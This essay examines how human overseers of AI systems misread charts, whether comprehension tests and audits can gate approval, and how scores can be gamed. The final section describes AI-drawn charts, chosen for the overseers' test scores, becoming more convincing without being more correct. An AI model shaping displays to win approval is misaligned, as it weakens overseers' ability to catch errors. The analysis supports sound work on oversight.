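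Chung and colleagues ran a larger experiment in May 2021, with 3,050 people and a table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases. Two thirds of the participants learned before seeing the table that they would earn $1 for a right answer. The next table gives the accuracy the researchers' statistical model predicts for people with below-average and above-average numeracy.

| | Unpaid, unwelcome | Unpaid, welcome | Paid, unwelcome | Paid, welcome |
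|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 41% | 45% | 40% | 39% |
| More numerate | 34% | 49% | 40% | 49% |

Among more numerate participants, the gap was 15 points without payment and 9 with it, but chance could explain the change. Payment did not raise overall accuracy, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about four points. One likely reason is that the task was hard. Nearly every group scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers, so most people were probably following a shortcut they thought was correct, and a dollar gave them no reason to change an answer they already believed.

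The order of the questions also mattered. Half the participants took a short numeracy test before they saw the table, and the congeniality bias did not appear in that half. Doing sums first may have put them in the habit of calculating. This is speculation, but testers could easily check it by giving some overseers a few neutral number questions before showing them a chart on a topic they care about.

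In an invented example of a successful payment, overseers who want a release read charts from past patches and say whether each patch reduced unauthorised actions. At the start, the testers offer half of them a bonus for each right answer. The charts with welcome results are as difficult to read as those with unwelcome results.

| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
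| Unpaid | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Paid | 78% | 72% | 6 points |

Payment reduces the gap by 14 points, almost entirely by improving answers to the unwelcome items. With 200 independent answers behind each percentage, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 2 to 26 points, so the test shows that payment helped but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

It also doesn't show why payment helped. Perhaps only 60% of the unpaid overseers worked out the unwelcome answers, and the bonus led another 12% to make the effort. In that case, without a bonus, some overseers would approve a bad patch because they misunderstood the chart. Or perhaps 72% worked out the answers in both groups, but one in six of the unpaid overseers who knew the answer gave a different one, so only 60% answered correctly. The bonus would then have made people answer sincerely, and without it some might approve a patch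 they knew was bad.

A third group could help distinguish these cases. Suppose the testers tell this group about the bonus only after taking the chart away, and it scores 80% on welcome items and 66% on unwelcome ones. Its gap is 14 points, 6 fewer than the unpaid group's. More honest reporting would then account for about 6 points of the 14-point improvement, and more careful reading for about 8. The split is rough because a late offer can also make people think again about what they remember, or guess more evenly if they don't know.

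A test with only welcome items would hide all of this. The unpaid overseers would score 80% and the paid ones 78%, so the employer would conclude that overseers read the charts fairly well and that bonuses are a waste of money. A company could easily write such a test by accident if it used charts of past successful releases and tested staff who want releases to succeed, because every right answer would be welcome.

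### Making the right answer easier to see

A display can reduce the bias if it does the difficult calculation for the reader. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with tables like Kahan's, about either a skin cream or whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affects support for Islamic extremism. People answered once, then saw the same table again with help. In the first experiment, with 974 people in the UK, the help was a text that explained how to do the calculation. In the second, the table included the percentages.

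The explanation reduced the bias only slightly, while the percentages reduced it substantially. Seeing the table a second time could also have helped, but people in the first experiment saw it twice too and improved much less, so the percentages probably account for most of the improvement. Gustafsson and colleagues contrast this with earlier research by Baker and others, where making the difference between the numbers more obvious reduced the bias only a little. People in that study still had to realise that they needed proportions and calculate them.

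The same choice arises when an AI system draws a chart. A bar chart of the four counts from the skin cream table would invite the same mistake, because its tallest bar, at 223, suggests that the cream works. A chart with two bars, showing that 75% of users and 84% of non-users got better, would give readers the right comparison. An AI agent that plots counts when the overseer needs rates therefore makes it easier for an overseer who wants a particular answer to find it in the chart.

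Readers' beliefs can affect how they read even a well-chosen chart. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (Xiong, Stokes and colleagues, 2022), people estimated correlations from scatterplots. The same points appeared sometimes with meaningful axis labels, such as the number of environmental regulations and air quality, and sometimes with only "X" and "Y". People were more accurate with the "X" and "Y" labels. They overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they believed that the two things were strongly related, and underestimated it by about as much when they believed that the two were unrelated.

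A shift of 0.1 will rarely turn a strong relationship into a weak one, but it could matter in a close decision. The experiment measured what people believed, not what they wanted, so prior beliefs explain the result at least as well as motives do.

Plain labels could also be an easy precaution for overseers. The bars on the patch chart could be labelled "version A" and "version B", in random order, until the overseer has recorded which version had more unauthorised actions and by how much. She would then have to commit to a reading before she knew whether she liked it. This only works if nothing else on the chart, such as a date or a cheerful title, reveals which version is which.

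Explanation plots are harder to test in this way. Suppose an overseer dislikes a loan model and hopes to find that it relies on applicants' postcodes. To see whether people read a plot less accurately when it disappoints them, testers could show half the readers a plot on which "postcode" has the longest bar and the other half the same plot with the postcode and income labels swapped. But one of the plots would be false about the model, as when Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names in their experiment. To test whether readers understand the model itself, testers would need two real models, one that relies on postcodes and one that doesn't, and would have to check readers' predictions against what each model does.

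### Wishful readers in a hurry

Time pressure can make people rely more on what they already believe. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), in *Rapid responding increases belief bias*, asked people whether conclusions followed logically from a pair of statements. When people had to answer within ten seconds, they gave fewer logically correct answers and showed more belief bias, which is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might accept "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers, even though that doesn't follow from the two statements.

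Overseers who don't read the charts could produce a large congeniality bias by themselves. Suppose 20% of answers are rapid guesses that always pick the welcome option, and the other 80% come from careful readers who are right 75% of the time on every item. Accuracy on welcome items is 0.8 × 75% + 20%, or 80%. On unwelcome items it is 0.8 × 75%, or 60%. The unpaid overseers in the payment example had the same scores, but here nobody who read the charts was biased. Testers could identify the rapid guesses from response times, so they should calculate the gap both with and without them.

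Haste can also narrow the gap. In the model of uneven effort, skilled readers attempted the full calculation 75% of the time when the shortcut gave an unwelcome answer and 25% of the time when it gave a welcome one. If a deadline halves both figures, accuracy falls from 67.5% to about 34% when the correct answer is welcome and from 22.5% to about 11% when it is unwelcome. The gap shrinks from 45 points to about 23, but only because more people follow the misleading shortcut whether or not they like its answer. A smaller gap under a deadline is therefore an improvement only if accuracy has not fallen on items whose correct answer is unwelcome.

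## Comprehension tests as a condition for approval

In most comprehension experiments, scoring badly has little consequence. An employer could make a test a condition for approval, so that an overseer who fails questions about the patch chart cannot release the agent. The test then has to measure each person accurately, whereas researchers mostly compare groups, in which lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel out. Like a payment for accuracy, the requirement may make an overseer read more carefully, but it may also lead her to memorise answers, and it tempts her manager to pick an easy test.

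### Pass marks

Suppose a test has ten true-or-false questions and the pass mark is eight. If a person has probability p of getting each question right, and the answers are independent, the chance of exactly k right answers is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. For someone who guesses, p is 0.5, so each of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers is equally likely. Eight right answers can occur in 45 ways, nine in 10 ways and ten in one way. The guesser therefore passes 56 times in 1,024, or 5.5% of the time.

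People who understand only part of the material are a bigger problem. Someone who would answer 70% of all such questions correctly falls short of the standard but passes 38% of the time.

| Pass mark | Guesser (50%) passes | 70% reader passes | 90% reader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 65% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 15% | 74% |
| 32 of 40 | 0.01% | 11% | 98% |

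Raising the pass mark from eight to nine keeps out more weak readers but fails a quarter of the good ones. The best pass mark depends on how much worse it is to let a weak reader oversee the AI than to delay approval while a good reader retakes the test. With a longer test, fewer weak readers pass and fewer good readers fail, but few overseers would answer 40 questions before every approval.

Retakes weaken the condition considerably. With three attempts, each using fresh questions, the 70% reader has a 76% chance of passing at least once, and the guesser has a 16% chance. An employer who allows retakes should average the scores or require training between attempts.

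A total score also lets an overseer pass while missing the questions that matter most. She could answer eight questions about labels and colours correctly and miss the two about whether the patch had any real effect. Requiring correct answers to both of those questions would prevent this, but someone who answers each question correctly 90% of the time would fail 19% of the time. It is better to ask several questions about each crucial point, or to have an examiner who can follow up on a doubtful answer.

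### Why a working product is not enough

A comprehension test is needed only if people can produce good work with AI without understanding it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 software developers who had never used the Python library Trio. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the study, participants knew a quiz would follow.

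The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the gap is large either way. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs. The group with AI was not clearly faster.

Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

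| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it fix and check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

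These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. The table justifies a further experiment that assigns people to these ways of working, but it is too early to require overseers to adopt one.

The quiz covered Trio in general, so it doesn't show whether people understood the code they had just submitted. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets of it included in the questions.

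Students with the agent wrote more accurate programs but did much worse on the comprehension questions. Among students who used it, novices submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. Among students with similar background knowledge who used the same tool, program accuracy was almost unrelated to comprehension. An employer therefore can't assume that someone who submits a working program could explain it.

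However, some questions tested memory, for example by asking which of two logically equivalent snippets was in the student's code. The agent group did worse on every type of question except the one that asked how the website would change if a snippet changed, which is probably the most useful of the four types for oversight. Some of the group's lower scores may reflect poorer recall of code that an overseer could look up.

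The study also includes a method for writing questions about a display that only one person will ever see. Balepur and colleagues had an AI model fill in question templates and write wrong options based on each student's code. To check for giveaways, two students answered 12 pilot questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Testers could do the same with charts. If colleagues who have not seen the patch chart can answer most of the questions about it, the wording gives the answers away.

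### A minimum level of understanding

How much does an overseer need to understand? Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, call the minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, a person can still click "approve" but can no longer oversee the system in any useful sense. They divide the necessary understanding into three capacities:

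- Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in what the AI produced. The overseer of the patched agent would notice that the chart's axis starts at 4%.
- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning without the AI's summary. She could work out from the logs how the agent should have calculated its rate.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when work should stop. She would not approve the agent for customers' accounts on the strength of tests that used only sample files.

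Strength in one of the three capacities cannot make up for failure in another, so they should not be combined into a single score. Lin and colleagues want institutions to check all three periodically, without AI assistance. They suggest asking software engineers to diagnose a planted bug and doctors to review patient records that contain deliberate errors.

They also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of declining gradually. They argue that this happens because automation takes away people's practice at reasoning, but they do not measure it. A minimum standard doesn't depend on a sudden collapse, though. If oversight gets steadily worse as understanding declines, an employer still has to choose a minimum level of understanding, as with a pass mark.

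Their advice for when people cannot reach the threshold is more useful, because an employer who finds that nobody can pass will be tempted to lower the pass mark. They say the institution should instead redesign the work, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

### How comprehension audits would work

Bodkin and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for tying approval to understanding. In their comprehension audits, independent technical experts would work for months inside a company that builds the most advanced models and examine the people responsible for its AI-produced research.

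An audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. It could include hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, either at random or because something suggests that nobody looked at it closely. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team.
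2. They notify the team and schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to cram. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold.
3. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned after the work was finished.
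4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. The team can correct a draft of the report and appeal against the final version. A review board decides the appeal, mainly from the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. The pause continues during an appeal and ends once auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Failures do not lead to discipline for the individuals involved or affect their performance reviews.

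The required depth of understanding depends on the topic.

| Depth | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design of the system, behaviour of the code, reasons for research decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | Processes inside the AI model, root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest tier answers the objection that nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do. But the middle tier looks too lenient for people who approve work on the basis of charts. The patch chart is an analysis of results, so the overseer would need only familiarity with it, which means knowing how the agent derived its figures and what anomalies the records contain. Errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension. An overseer who knew that each bar was based on 1,000 runs might therefore pass even if she took a difference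 of six runs as proof that the patch worked.

### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small sample, so most contributions would go ahead without an examination. The purpose is to find out whether a company is losing its understanding in general. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a failure rate of 5%, that chance falls to 58%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to also look for warning signs when failures are rare.

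The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, 17 audits would still have a 94% chance of finding one at a failure rate of 25%, so the plan can work even if auditors miss some. False alarms are a bigger problem. If auditors wrongly failed 5% of teams that understood their work, 17 audits of competent teams would have a 58% chance of producing at least one unjustified pause, so the appeal process is essential.

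### Less review, and no trial yet

Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to show that the problem is real. They compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. The projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

The share of pull requests that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80% where the researchers found no sign of AI use. It was typically eight percentage points lower where they found signs of it, but this gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally. For accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout.

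Reviewers also wrote far fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. However, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code. Multiplying these figures suggests that the total number of comments stayed level or rose slightly, so reviewers seem to have been doing about as much as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures describe different groups.

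Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say, and automatic tools may now catch the small mistakes that people used to comment on. But developers' own reports also suggest reduced understanding. In the survey *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was meant to do and reviewed fewer pull requests.

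Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried comprehension audits in practice, and they describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a three-month pilot at a leading AI company with two auditors and 22 audits. The auditors would have no power to stop anything. They would grade separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

According to the proposal itself, a pilot might find no gaps either because the staff understood their work or because the audits couldn't detect ignorance. The organisers could find out which by also auditing a few capable engineers on contributions they had no part in. If those engineers passed after a quick look at the documents, the audit would be too easy.

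The audits might also help by making people expect questions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and showed less automation bias. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, and an announced audit may not make a careless person feel accountable.

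### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. These rules would normally cover a bank's loan model but probably not an agent that repairs software.

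Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a comprehension test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it also doesn't specify how providers should make overseers aware of automation bias. They expected technical standards to give more guidance, but the standards bodies had not published any at the time. A provider might therefore only display a warning that people tend to rely too much on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because the article requires effective oversight.

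Awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that someone was biased. Courts had no standard test for automation bias, so they were expected to depend on experts, who might look at how quickly an overseer approved each case. The duty to make correct interpretation possible should be easier to check, because questions about what an output means can have right answers.

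The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A comprehension test would be one sensible way to show competence, although the Act doesn't require one.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions treated software for time-critical decisions as a regulated medical device, partly because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. This approach regulates the software rather than testing whether clinicians understand it. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers can no longer rely on the 2022 wording.

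### Coaching and cheating

Once test scores matter, people will prepare for the test. Overseers who learn to check where an axis starts because the test always asks about it will read charts better. But memorizing that the answer to the first question is "an eighth" won't help them read the next chart.

Testers can tell whether overseers understand charts or were only coached for the test by giving them an unfamiliar chart with a different fault. If overseers get 90% right on the practised chart and 60% on an equally hard new one, most of their preparation did not carry over. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends measuring skill without assistance, after a delay and on new kinds of problem, which would reveal most coaching.

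People will also cheat on comprehension tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and some used it on the quiz. In a third pilot, people scrolled between questions to find hints. These participants were crowd workers with little to gain from a good score, so overseers who must pass a test before a release can go ahead may be more tempted. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by recording screens and splitting the quiz into pages.

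An oral examination makes both coaching and cheating harder, because the examiner can ask why an answer is true. But Lin and colleagues warn that people give formulaic answers to routine checks when their employer rewards speed. They recommend asking questions specific to the case and checking only where the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

### Examiners who depend on the examined

An auditor who fails a company's work may lose its business or cooperation, and an internal auditor may face pressure from a manager who wants to release on time. Bodkin and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules, a board that supervises auditors, and eventually a legal requirement that companies not choose their own auditor. They admit that the few existing organisations with the right expertise mostly depend on the voluntary cooperation of a few AI companies, which puts their independence in doubt.

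The most serious objection is that auditors may grade leniently to keep the client, and a larger sample does not solve this. Honest mistakes vary from one audit to the next, so 17 audits will probably catch what one misses, but a wish to keep the client makes every grade more lenient. Having outsiders regrade a random selection of recordings without knowing the original grades would partly address the problem. If they fail many more teams than the auditors did, the auditors are too lenient.

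OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing whether the staff understand their work.

### Cost

The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting auditor training. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. At this rate, 17 audits a quarter would keep one or two auditors busy, while the 90 audits needed to reliably detect a 5% failure rate would require about eight auditors. A leading AI company can easily afford either, although qualified experts are scarce.

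The time that testing takes is a much stronger objection where overseers make many small decisions. A bank could not hold a 90-minute examination for every loan, but it could ask its overseers three or four questions about each case in a random sample and keep oral examinations for decisions that affect many customers, such as approving a new version of the loan model.

### Knowledge spread over a team

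Modern research is too large for one person to understand fully, so the audits require only that at least one contributor can answer each question. This is reasonable, but it makes passing easier than one might expect. If each of five people understands a random 60% of a project, the chance that at least one of them can answer a given question is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%.

Some failures are visible only to someone who understands several parts at once. To notice the false figure on the patch chart, a person might need to know that the agent crashes when it meets a locked file, that the counting script treats crashes as clean, and that the patch made crashes more common. There is only about a 70% chance that one of the five people knows all three facts. People who don't know all three could still find the problem by talking to one another, but they would have to know whom to ask. *Understanding-First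 AI Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that stored knowledge contributes to collective understanding only if people can connect it to what they do.

Auditors should therefore include questions that require several people's knowledge, and see whether the team can answer them together. When one person approves releases alone, auditors should also test that person separately, because a colleague's understanding of the counting script does little to help an overseer who never speaks to that colleague.

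### Displays that raise scores

If approval depends on a score, an employer can raise the score by changing the display. Such a change can help readers, as when Gustafsson and colleagues added percentages to a table and readers became less biased. But a designer could also print the answers to the expected questions above the chart. An overseer would get a perfect score by copying "the patch cut the rate by an eighth", whether or not the logs support it.

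The risk grows if an AI system draws the charts and a developer keeps the versions on which overseers score best. Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Selecting charts by test scores could have a similar effect on the charts if the answer key is based on the charts themselves.

Suppose a new design raises overseers' scores on routine questions from 70% to 90%. The testers also show the overseers charts with planted errors and give them access to the logs. Overseers catch 50% of these errors with the old design but only 30% with the new one, perhaps because the new chart looks so clear that they stop checking. If the overseers' main job is to catch errors, the employer should reject the new design, even though more of them would pass the test with it.

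To make this kind of comparison fair, someone other than the designer should write the questions, keep them secret until the test and take the correct answers from the logs. The planted errors should also change between tests. Otherwise designers will learn to make those particular errors easy to spot, and the score will again rise faster than the overseers' ability to find new errors.
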